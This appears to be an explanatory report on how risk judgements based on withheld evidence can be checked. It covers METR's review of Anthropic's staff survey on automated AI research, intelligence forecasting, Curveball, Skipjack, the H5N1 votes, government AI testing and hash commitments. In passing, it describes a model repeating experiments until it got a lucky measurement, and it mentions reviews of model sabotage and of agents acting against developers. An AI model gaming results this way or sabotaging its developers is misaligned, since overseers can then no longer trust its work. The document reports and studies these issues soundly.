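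### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that anyone had used it to automate a dangerous field of research during months of public use. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the evidence in the report alone.

This is a fair way to judge a model after release, but it cannot help a company that has to decide beforehand or that uses a model only internally. Much of the evidence that reassured METR in May did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The good outcome is also weak evidence that the survey was reliable, since a poor method will often give the right answer when the true risk is low.

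The argument had two gaps that a better survey could not have filled. First, METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher. Progress might be far faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if humans still chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the reasoning.

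Anthropic gave METR more evidence privately, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this evidence meaningful, but not enough without evidence from outside the company.

### How the review worked

The review took nine weeks. On March 6, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the risk report and some results of its monitoring for faster progress. The two sides talked in a shared chat channel. METR sent its list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and finished reviews on April 27. It published on May 8. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

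Under the non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could say where any removals had been made. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also veto publication, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have had reason to ask why if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

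METR wrote one version of its review about the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the report by explaining the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". In the second, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the first, which is sensible because someone who read only the second could easily miss that an independent reviewer had found a mistake in the main result.

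Readers can check some of this themselves, because the system card gives the first answers and they can compare the two companies' published accounts. They cannot see the full questionnaire, anyone's individual answers or the follow-up messages. METR itself relied on summaries of those messages, and it learned about the missing answer because Anthropic told it. This kind of review is good at finding faulty reasoning in what a company discloses, but much weaker when the company withholds or misreports information.

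METR had used a similar approach to review Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR interviewed key Anthropic employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, but could not publish the answers. Anthropic revised its report in response to criticism. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

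The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 also used the staff survey as its main evidence of the limits to what the model could do alone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published two months before the review of the research section, already doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Private answers from Anthropic led METR to drop or soften some of its other criticisms. In one case, METR learned that a test on which the model had done worryingly well had methodological problems. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other tests had problems too.

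Anthropic had blacked out five passages of that report. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without giving the public much more information about the risk, although it thought one passage could have been partly released. The research section had no such redactions because Anthropic never included the sensitive material, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was right. Readers can see from a marked redaction that something is missing, and an outsider can be asked whether it matters, but when a company reports a survey in one sentence, readers cannot tell how much more there is to it.

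### When Anthropic must allow a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes outside review compulsory only if a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research. This means, roughly, that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of progress.
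- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

Neither condition would have applied to Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's assessment, so METR's review went beyond what these rules require. The first condition is also circular, because if Anthropic's staff wrongly judge that a model falls short, it does not bring in the outsiders who would check that judgement.

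Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company and is separate from management, can break this circle. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and recommended that it request one for the next report at the latest.

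Where the rules do apply, they are stronger than the agreement METR worked under. Anthropic promises to show reviewers everything except what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and to ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep details confidential where required but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, which would rule out the staff who answered its own survey.

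The policy also relies on employees to notice if the public version of a report misleads people. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic now guarantees it to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company says that it has grown and that some information is too sensitive to share so widely. This is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to compare the full and public versions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

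### From a survey to one officer's judgement

Anthropic asked its staff nearly the same question about Mythos Preview, but did not follow up with anyone:

| First answers | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 16 | 18 |
| The model can already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| It could probably do so within three months (for Mythos Preview, a 50% chance) | 3 | 4 |
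| Result after follow-up | 0, with one missing answer | No follow-up |

The first answers hardly changed, even though Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. With its standard set-up, it sped up the code in the test described above by a factor of 399, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6. Perhaps the models still lacked an ability that such tests don't measure, such as managing a vague task for a week. The staff may also have raised their standards as they got used to better models. With so few respondents, the similarity could be chance.

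Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had before. Not repeating the one-sided follow-up was an improvement, but assuming its result has much the same effect. Anthropic concluded that the answers were consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, replied that this was the wrong question, since the answers seem compatible with the opposite conclusion too. Nobody has shown how staff would have answered if the model were a true replacement, which we would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

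By this time the survey was no longer the main evidence. The threshold had changed to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of progress, and Anthropic said that Mythos Preview "does not seem close" to replacing them. It described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of applying the policy, who had talked to employees and watched their work. Anthropic conceded that it is inherently difficult to explain the basis for such a judgement to others.

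To give outsiders some idea of it, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the user kept finding factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement. These are recognisable weaknesses in a researcher. But Anthropic chose the examples, so readers cannot tell how often the model fails in these ways or how often it does well.

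A second judgement was even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's measure of its models' overall ability had started to rise between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. This could have been an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The researchers knew the work best, but they also had an obvious reason to credit themselves rather than AI.

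Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. But it estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power and faster work on single tasks does not speed up everything else. This reasoning is sound, but the estimate also depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which is itself a matter of judgement.

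Later decisions relied on this one. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.8, was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low. Any mistake about Mythos Preview could therefore have carried over to the judgement of Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Nobody can measure this speedup directly, because doing so requires estimating how fast the same people would have worked without AI.

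### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading companies also leave such decisions to insiders. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to management. One of the framework's thresholds depends on whether a model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. This question is close to Anthropic's and just as hard to settle with a test. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives internal councils a similar role. Neither framework requires the company to publish individual members' probabilities or how many members disagreed.

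In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR tested internal models, read unpublished evidence and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their secrets METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over its public report (METR, 2026). METR had more independence in this work than when it reviewed the survey.

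METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information from the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they learn whether the secret evidence mattered to the result. They could not learn that from Anthropic's one-sentence summary of its survey.

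## How have governments judged hazards from secret evidence?

Governments have judged hazards from secret evidence for much longer than AI companies have, and in some cases we know the outcome. Intelligence analysts have forecast wars and coups, and outside experts with special access have reviewed a classified cipher and unpublished research on a dangerous virus. There is limited evidence of how accurate such judgments have been, partly because US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many people think the agencies' poor reputation comes from a handful of cases, but that nobody can currently check whether this is true.

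### Does secret evidence improve forecasts?

Canada has the best data on forecast accuracy from a single intelligence unit. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in their internal drafts, but the finished reports did not include the numbers. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened.

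The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall rate of occurrence every time would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those too vague to be given a number, but the score would have stayed below 0.1 with either group included.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Raising their odds to the power of 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%, cut their typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. This correction, a form of extremizing, suited these forecasts because the events happened about half the time, unlike rare AI hazards. Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without first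 studying their own records.

Nobody gave the same questions to people without access to secrets, so the study cannot show how much the secrets helped. Some of the questions may also have been easy. In one published example, an analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

The United States came closer to a fair comparison. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), its intelligence agencies sponsored two crowd-forecasting systems between 2010 and 2020. One was a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts bet points on future events and the market price was read as the group's probability estimate. The other came out of an open tournament, in which a team called the Good Judgment Project beat academic and commercial rivals.

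Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at the agency that ran the tournament, and colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method had an error of 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.23 for the market. People often cite this as proof that talented amateurs beat analysts with secret information by about 30%. A *Washington Post* column had already made that claim in November 2013. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, and say they do not know what data the columnist had seen.

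The comparison also didn't separate the forecasters' skill from the effect of the method used to combine their forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the project's own open prediction market did about as well as the classified one. The winning method instead combined survey forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological profiles, and then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. A plain average of the open forecasters was notably worse than the classified market.

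The review and the comments beneath it raise several other doubts about fairness:

- Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it.
- The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as the superforecasters, so it was not a test of superforecasters alone.
- The classified market probably had too few active traders to work well.
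- Analysts chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble.
- The error score gave every question equal weight, however long it stayed open. An event that happens closes its question early, so the days before it count for more, and forecasters could gain by giving probabilities that were slightly too high. The project rewarded its survey forecasters on this score, while both markets used a different rule.

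The fairest test is to compare the two markets, and they did about equally well. Access to secrets therefore seems to have added little on these questions. But the government had been willing to ask all of them in public, so they probably didn't include the questions on which secrets matter most. The value of secret evidence about AI hazards will also vary by question. A company's unpublished test scores would nearly have answered the question of when AI would match top virologists, but they would have been much less useful for predicting how novices would do in a laboratory.

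A second comparison, published in 2018, set the classified market against the intelligence agencies' own reports. Two researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market as questions. Since the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated what probability each report implied. The table gives the average gap between each kind of forecast and what happened, in percentage points:

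| Forecast | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 30 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 37 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 42 |
| The same, allowing for later news | 39 |

The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more.

A member of the Canadian study's team objected that the readers had given their own forecasts first, which could have influenced their interpretations of the reports. Their forecasts and interpretations had a correlation of 0.52. Measured by squared error, the readers' own forecasts were not significantly less accurate than the market's, so the market had not clearly beaten even five individuals working alone. The researchers replied that two sensible forecasts of the same events will always be correlated.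 A reader's own forecasts also correlated with other readers' interpretations (0.26 on average, compared with 0.43 for the same reader's), and the researchers estimated that bias explained only about 12% of the variation.

The reply is partly fair, but we still cannot tell how accurate the judgments in the reports were. The wording of the reports conveyed probabilities poorly.

Everyone in this comparison had access to classified information, so it cannot show how much that information helped. Better evidence comes from a smaller result, in which readers updated their own forecasts after reading a report. The forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The readers may already have known much of the material. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the probability the report seemed to imply, and 32 of those changes improved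 the forecast. These readers apparently found the reports' reasoning useful even when they rejected the conclusion. Members of a panel that shares only numbers could not benefit in this way.

### The secrecy heuristic

People tend to trust information more when they think it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd showed this in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). In the first, people advising on foreign political candidates gave more weight to information described as secret than to public information. In the second, participants rated documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council more highly if the documents were supposedly secret.

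The researchers described one of their tests in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. The government had since released both papers, so the researchers could label the same text "secret" or "public". People also thought decisions were wiser when they believed the decisions were based on secret information.

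Trusting secret information more is sometimes justified. A state may classify a report because it comes from a well-placed spy, but it may also classify a rumour to protect the person who passed it on, and both get the same label. People who handle classified papers every day may be less impressed by the label, or they may have more reason to trust it. According to a comment beneath Arb's review, Goldstein and colleagues suggested the secrecy heuristic as one possible reason the classified market did worse.

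On a panel about hazardous AI, this tendency could affect both an expert who has been briefed and the colleagues who know about her briefing. If the whole panel is cleared, a facilitator could remove the classification marks from the documents before the experts read them, and ask the experts to rate each document's reliability before they estimate anything. No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps.

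### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies wrote such estimates by negotiating a common text, and any agency that disagreed could record a dissent. They had about three weeks to write this one. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a paper on software for group reasoning, notes that both parties in Washington later condemned the weapons reports as analytically inadequate.

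One of the firmest claims was that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. It was based almost entirely on the account of an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans question him. It passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about a hundred reports based on it without checking whether he was reliable. The only American known to have met him before the war did so in 2000 and came away with doubts.

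Not everyone who relied on the reports heard about those doubts. In autumn 2002, a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. CIA leaders later disputed how widely the warning had been shared. The CIA decided in 2004 that Curveball was a fabricator, and he told a newspaper in 2011 that he had lied.

Analysts also believed that other sources had confirmed his story. One of these was another Iraqi defector. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified this defector as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his earlier report, and the October estimate still used it.

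Compartments, which limit secret material to the people who need it, also hid overlap in the evidence. In February 2004, the CIA's head of analysis told staff that analysts had sometimes thought several sources had confirmed a claim about Iraq's weapons when all the information had come from one person. Reports described the same source in different ways, which protects a spy but makes it impossible to count the sources. This led analysts to double count evidence, a problem described in an earlier section.

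A fixed code number for each source, like the document codes suggested for Delphi panels, would have shown the overlap but not that Curveball was lying. To discover the lie, someone who knew how much the estimate relied on his reports had to talk to someone who knew how little anyone had checked them.

The public saw even less, because the unclassified version released a few days later left out many of the phrases that had marked judgements as uncertain. It also obscured an Air Force dissent about what Iraq's drones were for. Readers without a clearance, who could not see the evidence, therefore also had little idea how much the agencies doubted or disagreed about it.

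The failure helped bring about new standards for US intelligence analysis. *Better Together* tested whether people can apply those standards consistently. Fifteen raters judged the reasoning in 64 reports about made-up intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable, but averages over several raters were much more consistent, and the paper recommends at least three raters for each report. Consistent ratings would still not have been enough in 2002, because a rater who sees only the finished report cannot tell that two of its sources are the same man.

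### Five cryptographers and the Skipjack cipher

Governments have sometimes let outside experts see secret evidence and publish a verdict. In 1993, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the keys. It used Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed. Critics argued that nobody should trust a cipher that outsiders could not examine, so the government invited five cryptographers to examine it.

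The five came from universities, industry and a national laboratory. The NSA showed them the whole algorithm and explained how it had designed and tested it. They also ran tests of their own, but had only weeks for work that the agency had spent years on, so they relied heavily on its account. They did not give separate probabilities. In July 1993 they published a joint report with three conclusions:

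- Nobody was likely to break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack faster than trying every key.
- The cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

The first conclusion came from simple arithmetic. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 36 years to offset 24 doublings.

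The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. A team of academics that included Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon found a shortcut against a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds (the repeated steps that scramble a message), but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical shortcut against the full cipher. Skipjack uses one simple operation 320 times, and the team also showed that removing three of those uses would let a personal computer break the cipher in seconds.

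The panel was therefore right about shortcuts, as far as anyone knows, but its report did not show the public how narrow the margin was. The narrow margin may have been deliberate, since designers who understand a cipher well can stop adding rounds once it is strong enough. The panel's forecast about trying every key looks less accurate, because the US standards agency stopped approving Skipjack for new encryption after 2010, as 80-bit keys were becoming too short.

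The report also covered only the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the Clipper system's key recovery by forging a 16-bit checksum, which takes about 65,000 tries on average. Even a correct assessment of the cipher, Skipjack, therefore gave no assurance about the device that used it. Similarly, a panel that certifies only one safeguard on an AI model, or one of its abilities, gives no assurance about the rest of the system.

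### The votes on bird flu research

In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish the two laboratories' papers in full.

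Board members read the unpublished manuscripts and at first agreed unanimously to advise publishing the general findings but leaving out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this advice in December 2011. In March 2012, the board met again in private. It read revised manuscripts, heard from the lead scientists and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the Dutch one.

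The board gave several reasons for the change. The revised papers were clearer about what the viruses could do, and the Dutch scientists explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members had also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and the government had just announced closer oversight of such research.

The board received all of these before it voted again, so we cannot tell how much any one of them mattered, including the classified briefing. If members had written down a probability of misuse before and after each session, the board could have measured the briefing's effect and perhaps published that measurement without revealing what the briefing said.

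One member who voted against publishing the Dutch paper, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. Other participants disagreed. There is no public record of the closed sessions, so outsiders have little evidence for judging who was right.

Both papers had come out in full by June 2012. No known attack or outbreak has resulted, but such events are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of whether the board judged well. A vote is also harder to score than an estimate, because two members who agreed about the danger could have voted differently if one valued open science more.

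### The bioterrorism risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security took a much more mathematical approach. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, produced a secret ranking of 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probabilities at each step of a possible attack, such as which agent terrorists would choose, how they would obtain it and whether the authorities would stop them. A computer model then combined the estimates across 17 steps and added estimates of the harm.

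The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the Council's committee advised against using the assessment in its current form. It found the model too complicated and the documentation too poor for independent experts to reproduce the results. It also criticised reporting each agent's risk only relative to the others, which would produce the same ranking even if every risk fell tenfold.

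The committee's most fundamental objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events. Suppose, for example, that experts think attackers are equally likely to choose agent A, which would succeed 10% of the time, or agent B, which would succeed 8% of the time. The average chance of success is 9%. If a new vaccine cuts the figure for A to 1%, the model's average falls by half, to 4.5%. But attackers who know about the vaccine will switch to B and still succeed 8% of the time. If they would otherwise have chosen A, the vaccine has reduced the risk only from 10% to 8%.

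Experts could easily make the same mistake with AI. If a company blocks one dangerous use of its model, the experts should reconsider how likely attackers are to try each of the others.

No attack has tested the ranking. The Council found faults in it only because it could examine how the numbers were produced. Most of its objections would have applied whatever the secret intelligence contained. An outsider who saw the model and the questions, but none of the classified answers, could have raised several of these objections.

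### Secret government tests of AI models

Governments now also judge AI models in secret. An early case concerned nuclear weapons. Companies cannot easily test their own models in this area because much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is classified. In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, tested one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. Detailed results are not public.

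The two organisations later built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share, and the filter sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. The public can see that figure but not the findings that led the agency to choose those signs.

By August 2026, the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so outsiders could not list the models that the government had examined.

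The testing may go further than that programme suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios on December 6, 2026, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet.

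The article also gives background to that week's statements on cryptography. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian office for testing AI, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

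It is also unclear whether the pause was voluntary. Wheatley (2026) uses "told" rather than "asked" in the title *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. A company that is asked to pause can weigh the NSA's judgement against its own, but one that is ordered to pause may have to accept a judgement it cannot examine.

VandeHei names no official or employee as a source and describes the information as picked up during a week in Washington and San Francisco. Other outlets quickly repeated the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. For example, Constantin (2026) summarises the Axios report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and says that The Next Web had not verified it independently.

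Such a report may also reassure readers more than it should. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes survey experiments in which disclosures by unnamed officials could increase public support for using military force, because people took them as a sign that it would succeed. Something similar may happen with AI. VandeHei concludes that the government's approach "seems like smart, proactive thinking", and it may well be, but the article leaves out which models the government turned down, what the tests found, who made the decision and whether the companies could challenge it, so readers cannot judge the rejections.

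Even the officials involved may find it hard to learn from these decisions. Nothing happens after they reject a model, whether it was dangerous or harmless, so events will expose only the mistake of letting a dangerous one through. Officials who hear only about those mistakes are likely to become more cautious over time, even if they weren't too lenient to begin with.

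## How can a judgement be checked when its evidence is withheld?

Readers who can follow the reasoning behind an estimate can check much of it themselves, even if they could never have produced it. Suppose a panel gives a 12% chance that somebody misuses an attack on the P-256 curve before most systems have switched to newer encryption. The panel explains that it gave a 60% chance that the attack runs on ordinary computers, a 40% chance that an outsider then finds it in time, and a 50% chance that the outsider misuses it instead of reporting it.

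A reader who can see the figures behind the 12% can check the judgement in ways that the total alone would not allow. She might object that 50% is too low, because intelligence agencies are the outsiders most likely to find such an attack and would rarely report it. If two of the figures rest on the same briefing, she can ask how the panel allowed for that. If companies then switch two years early, and she thinks this halves the second figure, she can recalculate the total as 6%. She also has less reason to worry about which panellists own shares in an AI company, because she can judge the argument instead of the people making it.

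### Can a track record replace reasons?

People often trust forecasters whose reasoning they can't follow. Few of us understand the models behind a weather forecast, but we know the forecasts are usually about right. A minister could sensibly rely in the same way on the Canadian intelligence unit whose forecasts proved accurate. In one respect, a long record of accurate forecasts is better than visible reasons, because a persuasive argument can still be wrong.

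Checking forecasts against outcomes works much less well for rare events. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 separate hazards a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 82% if the true chance of each hazard was 1%, and still 36% if it was 5%. The result therefore favours the panel's estimate over the 5% figure by only about two to one.

A track record is hard to apply to new capabilities because it comes from older questions. Even top generalist forecasters were wrong by years about when AI would match leading virologists. A secret panel also needs a way to show its track record. If it chooses which old forecasts to declassify, it can look excellent by releasing only the accurate ones.

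### A summary with the details removed

The simplest remedy is to publish the argument and remove only the details that would do harm. For each step, the panel can give its probability, the type of evidence, how many members saw it, and what would change the estimate. The entry for the first step in the example might read: "60%, based on two tests and a written analysis that three of the five experts saw. It would rise above 90% if a second team got the attack to run."

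If a published summary lists the steps in the reasoning and the conditions that would change the conclusion, readers can check whether the conclusion follows and revise it if one of those conditions is met. They still can't tell whether the tests took place or whether the summary describes them fairly. Leaving the word "modest" out of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 changed what its staff appeared to have said. A cleared reviewer can compare the summary with the full text, as METR did under its non-disclosure agreement, but readers then have to trust the reviewer. The summary can also reveal too much. From an entry such as "would fall if users switched to longer keys", an attacker can learn that key length matters.

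Readers also need to know why text is missing. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted some text because publishing it would have made misuse more likely, and some because its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic also says its internal Stress-Testing Team received the redacted passages. A panel could go further and mark each redaction with the reason for it and who has read the missing text. Readers could then be more sceptical of a conclusion that depends mostly on passages removed for commercial reasons.

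### Sealing a judgement with a hash

A panel that can't publish its reasoning now can still prove later that the reasoning hasn't changed. It writes the reasoning in a file and publishes a cryptographic hash of that file, which is a short string calculated by a standard function. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. When the panel releases the file years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Cryptographers call a hash published for this purpose a commitment.

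Suppose the file contains only the panel's estimate as a percentage, the single character 5. Its SHA-256 hash begins ef2d127d. The hash of 6 begins e7f6c011, so similar files don't have similar hashes. But a reader could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The same method works on anything guessable, such as "yes", the name of a curve or a standard form with one blank.

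The panel can prevent this by putting a long random string $r$ in front of the message $m$ before applying the hash function $H$:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

If $r$ has 128 random bits, a reader would have to try about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ strings for each possible estimate. The panel keeps $r$ secret until it releases the file and $r$ together. Using a new random string each time also hides whether the panel has changed its estimate, since with a reused string an unchanged estimate would produce the same hash.

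A match proves that the panel had this exact file when it published the hash, but not that anything in the file is true. A dishonest panel could also seal one estimate of 5% and another of 60%, and later open whichever looked better. To prevent this, the panel has to keep a public list of all its commitments and open or explain every one. Publishing a hash also doesn't force anyone to release the file.

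In April 2026, Anthropic made commitments of this kind for software flaws it could not yet describe. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of flaw reports and working exploits in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged that the files "could be empty", because the hashes do not prove what the files contain.

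Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has sent its report to the software's maintainers, and the software's name when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the ledger, so outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they can't read a report that Anthropic withdrew before revealing it.

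Neither the April post nor the ledger's documentation mentions a random addition. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a fixed set of fields, including an identifier, a title, a description and technical details. The free text and the random-looking identifier probably make a whole record too hard to guess, so the omission may do no harm here. But if a panel hashed only a probability without a random addition, others could find it by guessing.

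The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or first listed it. A copy of the ledger that an outsider saved is better proof of timing.

The December 5 joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI contains no hash. If each company had published a hash of its findings before hearing about the other's, releasing the findings later could have shown whether they had found the same weakness independently. If the companies had added random data to the findings before hashing them, an attacker would have learned almost nothing from the hashes beyond what the statement already confirmed.

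### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In the form most useful here, someone proves that they ran a public program on a secret input and got a certain output. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits (2026), gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. The proof can show that the answer was 5 without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Checking such a proof can take milliseconds even if the original computation took hours, but someone must first write the claim as an exact computation, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains.

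In March 2026, Google used this method to announce a more efficient quantum attack on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that one version of the attack needs 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the computing resources. They withheld the circuit for the most resource-intensive step, which adds two points on the curve.

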